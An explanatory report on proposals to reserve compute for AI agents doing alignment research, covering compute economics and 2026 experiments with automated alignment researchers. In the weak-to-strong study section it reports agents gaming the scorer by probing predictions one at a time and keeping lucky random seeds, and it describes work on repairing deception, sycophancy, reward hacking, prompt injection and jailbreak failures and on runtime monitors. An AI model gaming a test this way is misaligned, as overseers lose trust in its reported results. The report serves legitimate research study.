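# Reserving Compute for Automated Alignment Research

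## What would it mean to reserve compute for automated alignment research?

Alignment research is research on how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to tell whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over much of the work, and they propose that the companies building the most capable models commit a large amount of computing power to it in advance. Compute means the capacity of AI chips over time, which developers use to train models, run experiments and run finished models. Reserving compute for automated alignment research means committing future compute to automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and interpret alignment experiments with little or no human direction.

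### Where the idea came from

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people need not solve the whole alignment problem themselves if they can build an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. He called this a minimal viable product for alignment, after the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel, and Leike thought it was often easier to recognise a good idea than to have one. He also argued that alignment had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that an automated researcher would let an organisation turn compute, and therefore money, into progress. Later proposals about compute rest on this argument.

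A year later, OpenAI made this company policy. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale it up with vast amounts of compute. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four years, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered the same goal and listed ways to fall short of it. One is underinvestment, where a developer has AI systems able to do the research but gives them too little compute, staff or time.

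By 2026 the discussion had moved from company pledges to possible government requirements. In July, staff of competing developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Slower development frees chips for other uses. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes using these chips to serve more customers and do more safety research, with a legal minimum for each.

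### Three uses of the same chips

A developer at the frontier divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means inference, the running of a trained model to answer questions, write code or do other paid work. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods of building them. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm, and alignment research is part of it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the division as a single constraint,

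x + s + i = 1,

where x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customer inference. Every unit of compute goes to exactly one use, so five more points for safety are five points that customers and capability research lose between them. Gan's starting allocation gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Those numbers belong to a scenario and describe no actual company.

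Figures are scarce, but Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 gives some idea of the proportions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers. By the article's estimate, at least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, and the remainder went to free public access. The breakdown has no line for safety research, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. It treats its compute as one shared resource, so the same chip can serve customers in the morning and run an alignment experiment in the afternoon. There are therefore few physical obstacles to moving compute to alignment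 research or to moving it back.

AI agents doing research use this pool both to run themselves and to run their experiments. When an agent reads papers, reasons or writes code, it uses compute for inference, just as a model serving a customer does. Experiments can also require training. For example, OpenAI's 2023 plan included deliberately training misaligned models to check whether the company's techniques would detect them. Each such test takes a training run, followed by many runs of the resulting model.

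In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026), the safety researcher Simon Lermen supposes 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second (tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write), or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. He assumes that when an agent is waiting for a result, other agents use its compute, so nobody has to hold chips for idle agents. He also assumes that the agents have enough compute for their experiments. Without it, thousands of agents would have ideas they couldn't test, so a reservation has to cover both running the agents and running their experiments. The right mix depends on the research. Carlsmith separates empirical alignment work, which experiments can check, from conceptual work, which people can mostly judge only by thinking about it. Conceptual work would presumably use nearly all its compute to run the agents.

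A developer that reserves compute for automated alignment research decides in advance that some of its compute will go to alignment rather than capability research. The same hardware, and mostly the same agents, could do either. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike divided research into designing and running experiments, which he expected machine learning in general to automate, and deciding what to investigate next, which he saw as his own team's job to automate for alignment. If he was right about the experiments, a developer with agents that can run them can use those agents for either kind of research.

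### Compute does not keep

A developer cannot save up compute now for automated alignment researchers that will exist in two years, because unused chip-hours are lost even though the chips themselves last for years. A hundred thousand chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and leaving them idle on Monday does not increase what they provide on Tuesday. Idle capacity also still costs money. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon oblige it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity.

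A company can store what compute produces, including trained models, data and research findings. The AI Futures Project worries that companies facing a limit on capability research would generate training data beforehand for this reason. Alignment researchers can similarly run some experiments today whose results will help later. But the proposals want compute for the work of AI researchers that do not exist yet, and nobody can do that work in advance.

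What a developer can reserve, then, is a claim on future capacity, a place in the queue, or money.

A claim on future capacity entitles alignment research to a set number or share of a developer's chips in a given period. This fits how developers already buy compute. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company must book much of it years in advance, before it knows how much its customers will use. A developer that has already committed money to chips for 2028 can also reserve some of them for alignment research.

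Under a priority rule, all chips stay in general use, but alignment research gets them first when it needs them. Until then, they can serve customers instead of sitting idle. But when the rule is applied, another team suddenly loses chips it has come to depend on.

Money can be saved for later use, unlike chip-hours, but it buys compute at whatever the price is then. Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeds the compute it has, and that compute bought at short notice typically costs more per unit. A fund that looks ample at today's prices could buy little in a shortage, which is when it is most likely to be used.

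### The terms of a reservation

Whatever its form, a reservation needs terms, and a headline percentage leaves most of them open.

A developer could reserve either a share of its compute or an absolute amount. In Gan's scenario a developer's compute doubles every six months, so a 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after half a year. If the developer instead promised a fixed amount equal to 5 percent of its compute on the first day, that amount would be about 0.6 percent of the total after 18 months, when its compute had grown eightfold. Gan's growth rate is an assumption, but it is close to an estimate cited by Lermen that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. Researchers can plan around an absolute amount, and it does not shrink if the developer does badly. Over any long period of growth it also becomes easy to honour, because it takes up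 a smaller share of the developer's compute.

A developer that pledges a share of its compute has to specify the total from which the share is taken. That total could be all its compute, its research compute alone, or the compute it has secured by some date, as in OpenAI's pledge. Anthropic's figures show how much these totals can differ. Twenty percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 would be about $1.8 billion, while twenty percent of the part that went to training, research and internal use would be about $1.2 billion. A developer could shrink the second amount further by arguing that training its next product is not research. The meaning of "secured" leaves even more room for interpretation. According to a count in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of capacity, most of which it has yet to receive. A fifth of that is $160 billion,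 spread over about a decade. If "secured" meant only the chips already running, the promise would be a small fraction of this.

Reservations also differ in when they start. A standing reservation applies from the day of the promise, as OpenAI's did. Human researchers can use the compute until AI systems are able to, and outsiders can see early on whether the developer delivers. A triggered reservation starts when an observable condition, the trigger, is met. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes pacing in this "if-then" form, in which resources move towards serving users or making further automation safer once automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk. When the AI Futures Project models the effect of its minimum shares, it starts them once AI can fully automate software engineering.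 With a trigger, the developer avoids years of forgone revenue or research. But the reservation works only if someone notices that the condition has been met and the developer then gives up compute it was using the day before.

Someone must also hold the compute. The simplest holder is the developer, which has the models, engineers and chips in one place, but its leadership can reassign the chips at any time. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet their safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. An outside holder does not answer to the developer's product teams, but it may have no frontier model to run on its chips, because the developer would still control access to the best automated researchers.

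Finally, the parties have to agree on what counts. OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge separate from its work on misuse, bias and economic disruption, which a looser promise to "safety" might have covered. Whether monitoring counts is a larger ambiguity. The AI Futures Project notes that safety can use compute "ahead of time", for science that might solve the problem, or "at runtime", for instance to watch models more closely while they work. In runtime monitoring, a second model reviews the first model's outputs and actions and flags suspicious cases. In some designs, monitors that use little compute pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. Monitoring needs more compute as traffic grows, since twice as many customers produce about twice as much text to check. It also protects only the system being monitored, whereas a research finding can protect every later model too. A developer that counted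 monitoring towards its reservation could therefore fill the quota as its business grew, without running any experiments.

Monitoring is harder to separate from alignment research when the monitored systems are the ones doing the research. Lermen calculates that his 10,000 agents would write about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time human researchers could read, so other AI systems would have to do most of the checking. That checking is part of doing the research, so it seems reasonable to count the compute it uses toward the reservation. Compute used to monitor the models that serve customers is better counted as part of serving customers.

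### The crunch period

Most of these terms matter mainly when developers are short of compute and time. The proposals are designed for a crunch period, when AI is speeding up AI research, rivals are close and every use of compute competes with staying ahead. Carlsmith describes the underlying danger with two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, people with safe access to capable AI use it to get better at handling the next generation. He fears that the first loop will run on fast, plentiful AI labour while safety work is still limited by slow, scarce human labour.

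Gan's scenario, which takes its dates from the AI Futures Project, gives rough numbers for such a period. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI dominates the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, and by the end the same compute produces capability research ten times as fast as at the start. Each chip-hour given to alignment therefore means giving up more capability progress as the period goes on, at a time when a competitor may be only months behind. The AI Futures Project offers its dates as an example and says it is highly uncertain how fast events would move. But if the period did last 18 months, capacity that takes 12 to 18 months to arrive would come in the last six months or as the period ended, even if the developer ordered it on the first day. For most of the period, compute for alignment research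 would have to come from chips that the developer had ordered earlier and would by then have other uses for.

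## How does automation make alignment research depend on compute rather than on people?

### Labour and experiments

Economists who model AI research treat cognitive labour (L) and experiments (E) as two inputs to a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of its inputs. Cognitive labour covers reading, having ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Experiments include training runs and tests of finished models. While people do the research, compute is used only for experiments, but once AI agents can do it, compute also provides the cognitive labour.

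The formula that most of this literature uses is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function,

R = [aE^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where R is research output and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of experiments. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how far one input can stand in for the other. If ρ is above zero, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. If ρ is below zero, they are complements: research needs both, and when one stays fixed, output has a ceiling that no amount of the other can lift. Many papers report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. It is the percentage by which the mix of inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1 percent, and it is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

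With a = 1/2 and ρ = −1, the formula becomes the harmonic mean, R = 2EL/(E + L). A team with E = L = 100 then has an output of 100. If its compute doubles and its staff stays the same, E rises to 200 and output to 133. Another doubling of compute brings output to 160, and unlimited compute would bring it only to 200, because the team is labour-bound. If the team could also double its labour, the first doubling of compute would be enough to bring output to 200.

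Automation lets it do that with chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write labour as

L = H + AK/c,

where H is the number of human researchers, K the compute that runs AI researchers, A the efficiency of the algorithms and c the compute that one AI researcher needs. Suppose AI supplies half of the team's 100 units of labour. Doubling all its compute now raises L to 150 as well as E to 200, and output to 171. If AI supplies all the labour, doubling compute doubles output, and so does the next doubling. The team has become compute-bound.

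An automated team also needs more chips. Suppose one chip supplies one unit of either research labor or experiments. If a team that used 100 chips for experiments replaced all its people with agents, it would have to split those chips, 50 for agents and 50 for experiments, and its output would fall from 100 to 50. It would need 200 chips to get back to 100. A reservation based on what alignment teams use for experiments today would therefore be too small for automated research.

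Whitfill and Wu's formula assumes an AI that can replace a human researcher. Automation may instead arrive task by task, and the tasks left to people can then still limit research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of necessary tasks, of which AI can do a share s. Even with unlimited compute, research cannot then exceed (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people could do alone, where σ measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about six times the human level when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent. If tasks cannot make up for each other at all, the limits are two and ten times. Nobody has estimated this σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of AI's effect on the whole economy and tests values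 from 0 to 0.83. If people must still review the agents' output, that review is one of the tasks that set the limit.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute's share of all spending on AI research and development, which should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. Developers already keep these figures for tax and internal accounting. A developer could calculate the same share for its alignment team alone, and a rising share would suggest that the team's output depends increasingly on its compute allocation. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) predicts that, on current trends, two researchers of equal ability but unequal budgets will produce unequal bodies of work. It raises the concern that research will come to depend on budgets without anyone having decided that it should.

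### From chips to researchers

The amount of labour a block of chips supplies depends on how many tokens each chip can produce and how many tokens an hour of research takes. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* divides the tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a person processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing, and gets about 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks that the models can already do. According to *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*, a summary on the blog Fighter's World, the calculation puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit), with about 480,000 of them used for inference. That makes roughly 15 workers per H100-equivalent used for inference.

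Other assumptions give quite different rates. The blogger Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert labour, again on tasks that models already solve. A chip running all day would then do 48 hours of work, or six eight-hour days. A higher figure comes from the 10^25 operations a day that Fighter's World gives for the 480,000 chips, or about 2 × 10^19 per chip. If a token takes 10^11 operations, each chip produces about 210 million tokens a day. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that a digital employee writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 2.9 million in an eight-hour day. On those assumptions, one chip does about 72 eight-hour days of work every day.

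Suppose a developer with 1.1 million H100-equivalents reserves 5 percent of them, or 55,000 chips, and runs agents on half of those. These 27,500 chips would supply the labour of 165,000 full-time researchers at Milkweed's rate, 400,000 at Epoch's and 2 million at the highest rate.

These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts of how much research would get done. The conversion from tokens to working hours assumes that every token is useful, and it applies only to tasks that models can already complete, which excludes much of what a good researcher does. A larger model would need more operations per token and so do less work per chip. Spending may also grow much faster than the work it buys. The investor Tunguz, commenting on OpenAI's account of its own agents, compares a 40-fold rise in compute spending with a threefold rise in hours of work. Even if only one in a hundred of these working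 days were worth a day of a human researcher's time, the 27,500 chips would still add the equivalent of between 1,650 and 20,000 researchers.

Some people already direct more agent work in a day than a human assistant could do. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1 percent of daily users at OpenAI were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day with Codex, the company's coding agent, across several agents at once.

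The conversion rate also changes over time. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, since each gain lets the same chips run more automated researchers. His central estimate is that, on tasks AI can already do, a unit of compute does about 2.5 times as much work each year as it did the year before. The studies behind this estimate give yearly gains ranging from about 9 percent to more than threefold. If the central estimate holds, a fixed block of chips would run about six times as many agents after two years. An allocation set in chips could therefore supply much more labour over time without anyone adding to it. Its capacity for near-frontier experiments would not grow in the same way, because the training runs they imitate keep growing.

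### Dividing an allocation

A developer has to divide its reserved chips between running agents and running experiments. The division is best when moving a chip either way would lower output. In the harmonic-mean example, with 200 chips that each supply one unit of either input, the best division is 100 chips for agents and 100 for experiments.

Suppose that a year later each chip can run 2.5 times as many agents. If the developer keeps the same division of chips, L rises to 250, E stays at 100 and output is 143. Moving about 22 chips from agents to experiments raises output to 150, because each agent now takes less compute and output is limited more by the number of experiments. The developer should shift chips toward experiments whenever the inputs are complements. If they were substitutes, it should shift chips toward agents, because the agents' reasoning could replace experiments that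 take more compute. If σ were exactly 1, the best division would not change.

Past spending gives a rough estimate of how much research depends on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a developer buys its inputs at least cost, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research from 1 percent more of that input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share of research spending at 59 to 75 percent, with a central value of 67 percent, and the rest goes to researchers. One percent more compute would then yield about 0.67 percent more research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports a surprisingly similar guess from a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who thought ten times the compute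 would make the programme perhaps five times faster. That implies a gain of about 0.7 percent for each percent of compute. The harmonic mean would give a gain of only 1.8 times for ten times the experiments, so it probably exaggerates how labour-bound capability research has been.

If AI labour cost as much as the human labour it replaced, these shares would suggest using two thirds of an allocation for experiments and one third for agents. But AI labour may turn out far cheaper. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the leading developer in late 2027 uses 35 percent of its compute for experiments and only 6 percent, about a sixth as much, to run about a million AI researchers at 50 times human speed.

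No developer has published how much of its research spending goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this and ask companies to release it. Until then, a developer can look for the bottleneck in its own research. If agents have many finished experiment plans and few chips to run them on, experiments need more of the allocation. If experiment chips sit idle because nobody has a good idea to test, agents need more.

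### How easily can labour replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu made the most direct attempt to measure σ between research compute and research labour. They collected 27 observations of staff numbers, wages, compute prices and research compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and they estimated σ from how strongly developers responded by using more compute per researcher.

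The estimate of σ depended on how research compute was measured. Measuring it in raw operations gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. The second measure was near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of training runs as large as the developer's biggest that its research compute could support. This gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model rules out negative values, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero, the value for perfect complements. If σ is zero, more researchers without more near-frontier experiments would add nothing.

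The two results come from the same data but define an experiment differently. Raw compute became cheaper per unit, and developers spent more on it relative to labor, as we would expect if compute and people were substitutes. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew so quickly. Developers still spent more on these experiments relative to labor, which suggests that they could not replace them with people.

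Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Developers do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across their checks, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, and a value below 1 means that compute and labor are complements. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which describes the findings as inconclusive.

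Others argue from evidence in other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of σ = 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, calculates that if the two inputs are weighted equally and compute is held fixed, σ = 0.7 means unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Forethought finds that ceiling implausibly low and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at about 30 times or higher. It argues that factories have few equivalents to running smaller experiments, designing them better or stopping failed ones early. It also argues that factory estimates describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.

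The table shows how much the result depends on the parameter. Labour (L) and experiments (E) both start at 100 with equal weights, and only labour increases.

| ρ | σ | Output when labour doubles | Output when labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 133 | 200 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 137 | 400 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 140 | 3,200 |
| 0 | 1 | 141 | no ceiling |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 147 | no ceiling |

The choice hardly matters when labour doubles, and becomes decisive only when labour grows by a factor of hundreds or thousands. No industry has data on growth that large. Forethought therefore expects compute bottlenecks to have little effect early in automation and possibly a large one later.

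In the online discussion of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a commenter tested the low estimates against the past by imagining today's AI companies with the same staff but only a man with an abacus for compute. The kind of formula that predicts a low ceiling implies that modern chips would make these companies' progress only about four times faster. The commenter noted that compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human labour on frontier research has varied by three or four. A reply argued that the number of near-frontier experiments matters instead, and that this number has probably fallen slightly. The same disagreement splits Whitfill and Wu's results. Forethought has a good argument against the near-frontier view. If such experiments were the bottleneck, their decline should have slowed AI progress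 over the past decade, and it did not.

The dispute over σ matters less for a compute reservation than for forecasts of runaway progress. Those forecasts hold compute fixed and estimate how much progress extra labour alone can produce. A reservation adds compute, which the developer can use to run both agents and experiments, so output rises whatever σ is. But σ determines how long a fixed reservation stays adequate. If labour can replace experiments, the alignment team gets more and more out of the same chips as agents become more efficient. If it can't, the team soon has more ideas than it can test and needs more chips to test them.

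### Does alignment research need fewer experiments?

None of these estimates concerns alignment research. Whitfill and Wu's come from companies whose main research was on building stronger models, and the figure of 0.7 comes from US manufacturing. The mechanism carries over to alignment research, which also needs thought and tests, both of which compute can supply, but the numbers may not. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. That seems right for a study of how deception arises during the training of a frontier model, but much less so for a test of whether a finished model deceives its users, which requires running the model many times but not training it again.

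Some alignment research, such as Carlsmith's conceptual work, needs hardly any experiments. A field with a lot of this work would have a low a, the weight of experiments in the formula. When ρ = 0, output is E^a × L^(1 − a). This example uses Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.67 for a in capability research and a purely illustrative 0.2 in alignment research. On these assumptions, giving each field ten times as much AI labour and no more experiments would speed up capability research by a factor of 2.1 and alignment research by a factor of 6.3, about three times as much.

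The premise is plausible for part of the field, but it supports less than it first appears to. A low a suggests that alignment gains more from automation itself, which makes labour cheaper, and that most of a reservation should go to running agents. It gives no reason to think that alignment gains more from each further doubling of its allocation. Once compute supplies both inputs, doubling a field's compute doubles its output in this model, whether the field relies mostly on thinking or mostly on tests.

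Capability research can also make do with fewer or smaller experiments. Forethought's examples of what abundant labour could do, such as better ideas for algorithms and smaller tests, are all ways of improving capabilities with less compute. The alignment work that needs the fewest experiments is also work that people can mostly judge only by reasoning about it, so the human checking it needs may stay scarce even when AI labour is abundant.

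Another reason alignment might gain more from AI labour is that it may be short of people now. Leike thought in 2022 that the field had more promising projects than researchers. Suppose an alignment team has labour L = 50 and experiments E = 150, so that its output under the harmonic mean is 75. Doubling its labour would raise output to 120, while doubling its experiments would raise it only to 86. But the team Leike went on to lead at OpenAI reportedly lacked compute as well, so alignment teams may not have experiments to spare.

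Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues note that such trials would be cheaper with AI agents in place of people. They also suggest an even cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. A developer could put those three questions to the heads of its alignment team and its capability research, and compare their answers before deciding how much compute to reserve.

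## How well do AI systems do alignment research today?

Reserving compute is worthwhile only if AI systems can use it to do useful alignment research. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether they can. In two of them, agents were asked to raise a score and raised it well above what human researchers had reached. In the third, agents had to answer open questions and write papers, which the researchers who knew each question best rejected.

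### Repairing failures that benchmarks can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing ten known alignment failures in small open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The failures included deception (under pressure from a user, stating something the model knows to be false), sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

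In each run, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before testing it. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it to a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The rules forbade agents from using benchmark data or copying behaviour from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the training method.

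For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half its gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks for the same failure. A geometric mean multiplies its terms, so a method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero. A method also failed if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

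Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for reward hacking, on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. On a further benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The improvements mostly held up in Petri, an open-source tool in which one model creates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another.

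The repairs for all ten failures made instruction following worse, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, according to the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. These methods passed the capability check because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The paper's title is narrower than the blog's, omitting "Reliably" and adding "Well-characterized". It is also more accurate, because all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and the agents needed several per failure. Chen and colleagues had one team optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 percent on the other.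 Three larger teams, each optimising one jailbreak benchmark, had the same problem.

Another test was closer to the use described in the compute proposals, where a model helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent. This is impressive for 60 hours of work, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit used to score the result, and that audit covered only ten kinds of failure, far fewer than Anthropic's full training has to address.

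### The contest with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had done technical safety research for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. These researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to surpass it.

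Anthropic gives deception as an example, where the human ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average and the agents' best methods closed 85 percent on average across runs. This compares typical human ideas with the best results of long searches. Anthropic puts the difference between the best human method and the best agent method much lower, at 20 percent.

The conditions were also unequal, because the researchers wrote a proposal and never saw a result, whereas the agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure and kept the best. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. But a zero can mean that the method failed to improve just one benchmark, and a researcher with a second attempt might have fixed that. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison either. They see it as support for a division of labour in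 which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

Cost is a stronger argument for the agents. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost at most $960 in inference, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human idea. The $4 does not include the cost of the chips that trained and tested the models.

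Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. They gave 30 runs one human proposal each to implement faithfully and then improve, and let 30 other runs choose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. Every run began by reading the human literature, so this result doesn't mean that human ideas are useless. The researchers had read that literature too, and for deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. In a separate test on jailbreaks, five agents given five different human ideas searched more widely for about the first 20 methods, then converged on similar approaches.

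### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), addressed a problem closer to the long-term worry about alignment, which is how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stood in for the human supervisor and a stronger one for the advanced AI. The agents had to train the strong model well using only the weak model's often mistaken judgments.

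Accounts of the study give the result as 97 percent for the agents against 23 percent for two human researchers. These are neither accuracies nor success rates. The measure is "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (P_trained − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak),

where P_weak is the weak teacher's performance, P_ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers, and P_trained is what it achieves with the weak teacher. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75. A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

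The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Unlike the $4 in the later study, this figure includes the compute for training models. This comparison was also uneven, because the researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

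The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained with many random seeds and kept whichever run happened to score highest. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But unlimited scoring still let the agents optimise for the test, so results on other tasks are a better guide to what they had discovered.

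Those results were mixed. With some retuning, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, both above the human baseline. The second method that Wen and colleagues tried reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had reached a PGR of 0.78. If they are right, the 0.97 method has not yet been tried at production scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the production trial badly, and they tested only one way of getting the model's judgments. So far, the study's most striking result applies to two small models and a few datasets.

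Wen and colleagues got more benefit from human guidance than the later study did. When they gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as interpretability or reweighting the data, the team improved faster and finished with a higher PGR than nine agents without directions. The undirected agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR just under three times the human baseline, but below 0.7. Giving agents detailed ideas that Claude had generated in advance made the search much worse. Agents may benefit from working in different directions but not from being told exactly what to try. This is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues found no link between the diversity of the agents' ideas and their progress.

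### Research questions without a score

Both Anthropic studies gave the agents a number to improve, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did not. It took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for inference and separate credit for chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

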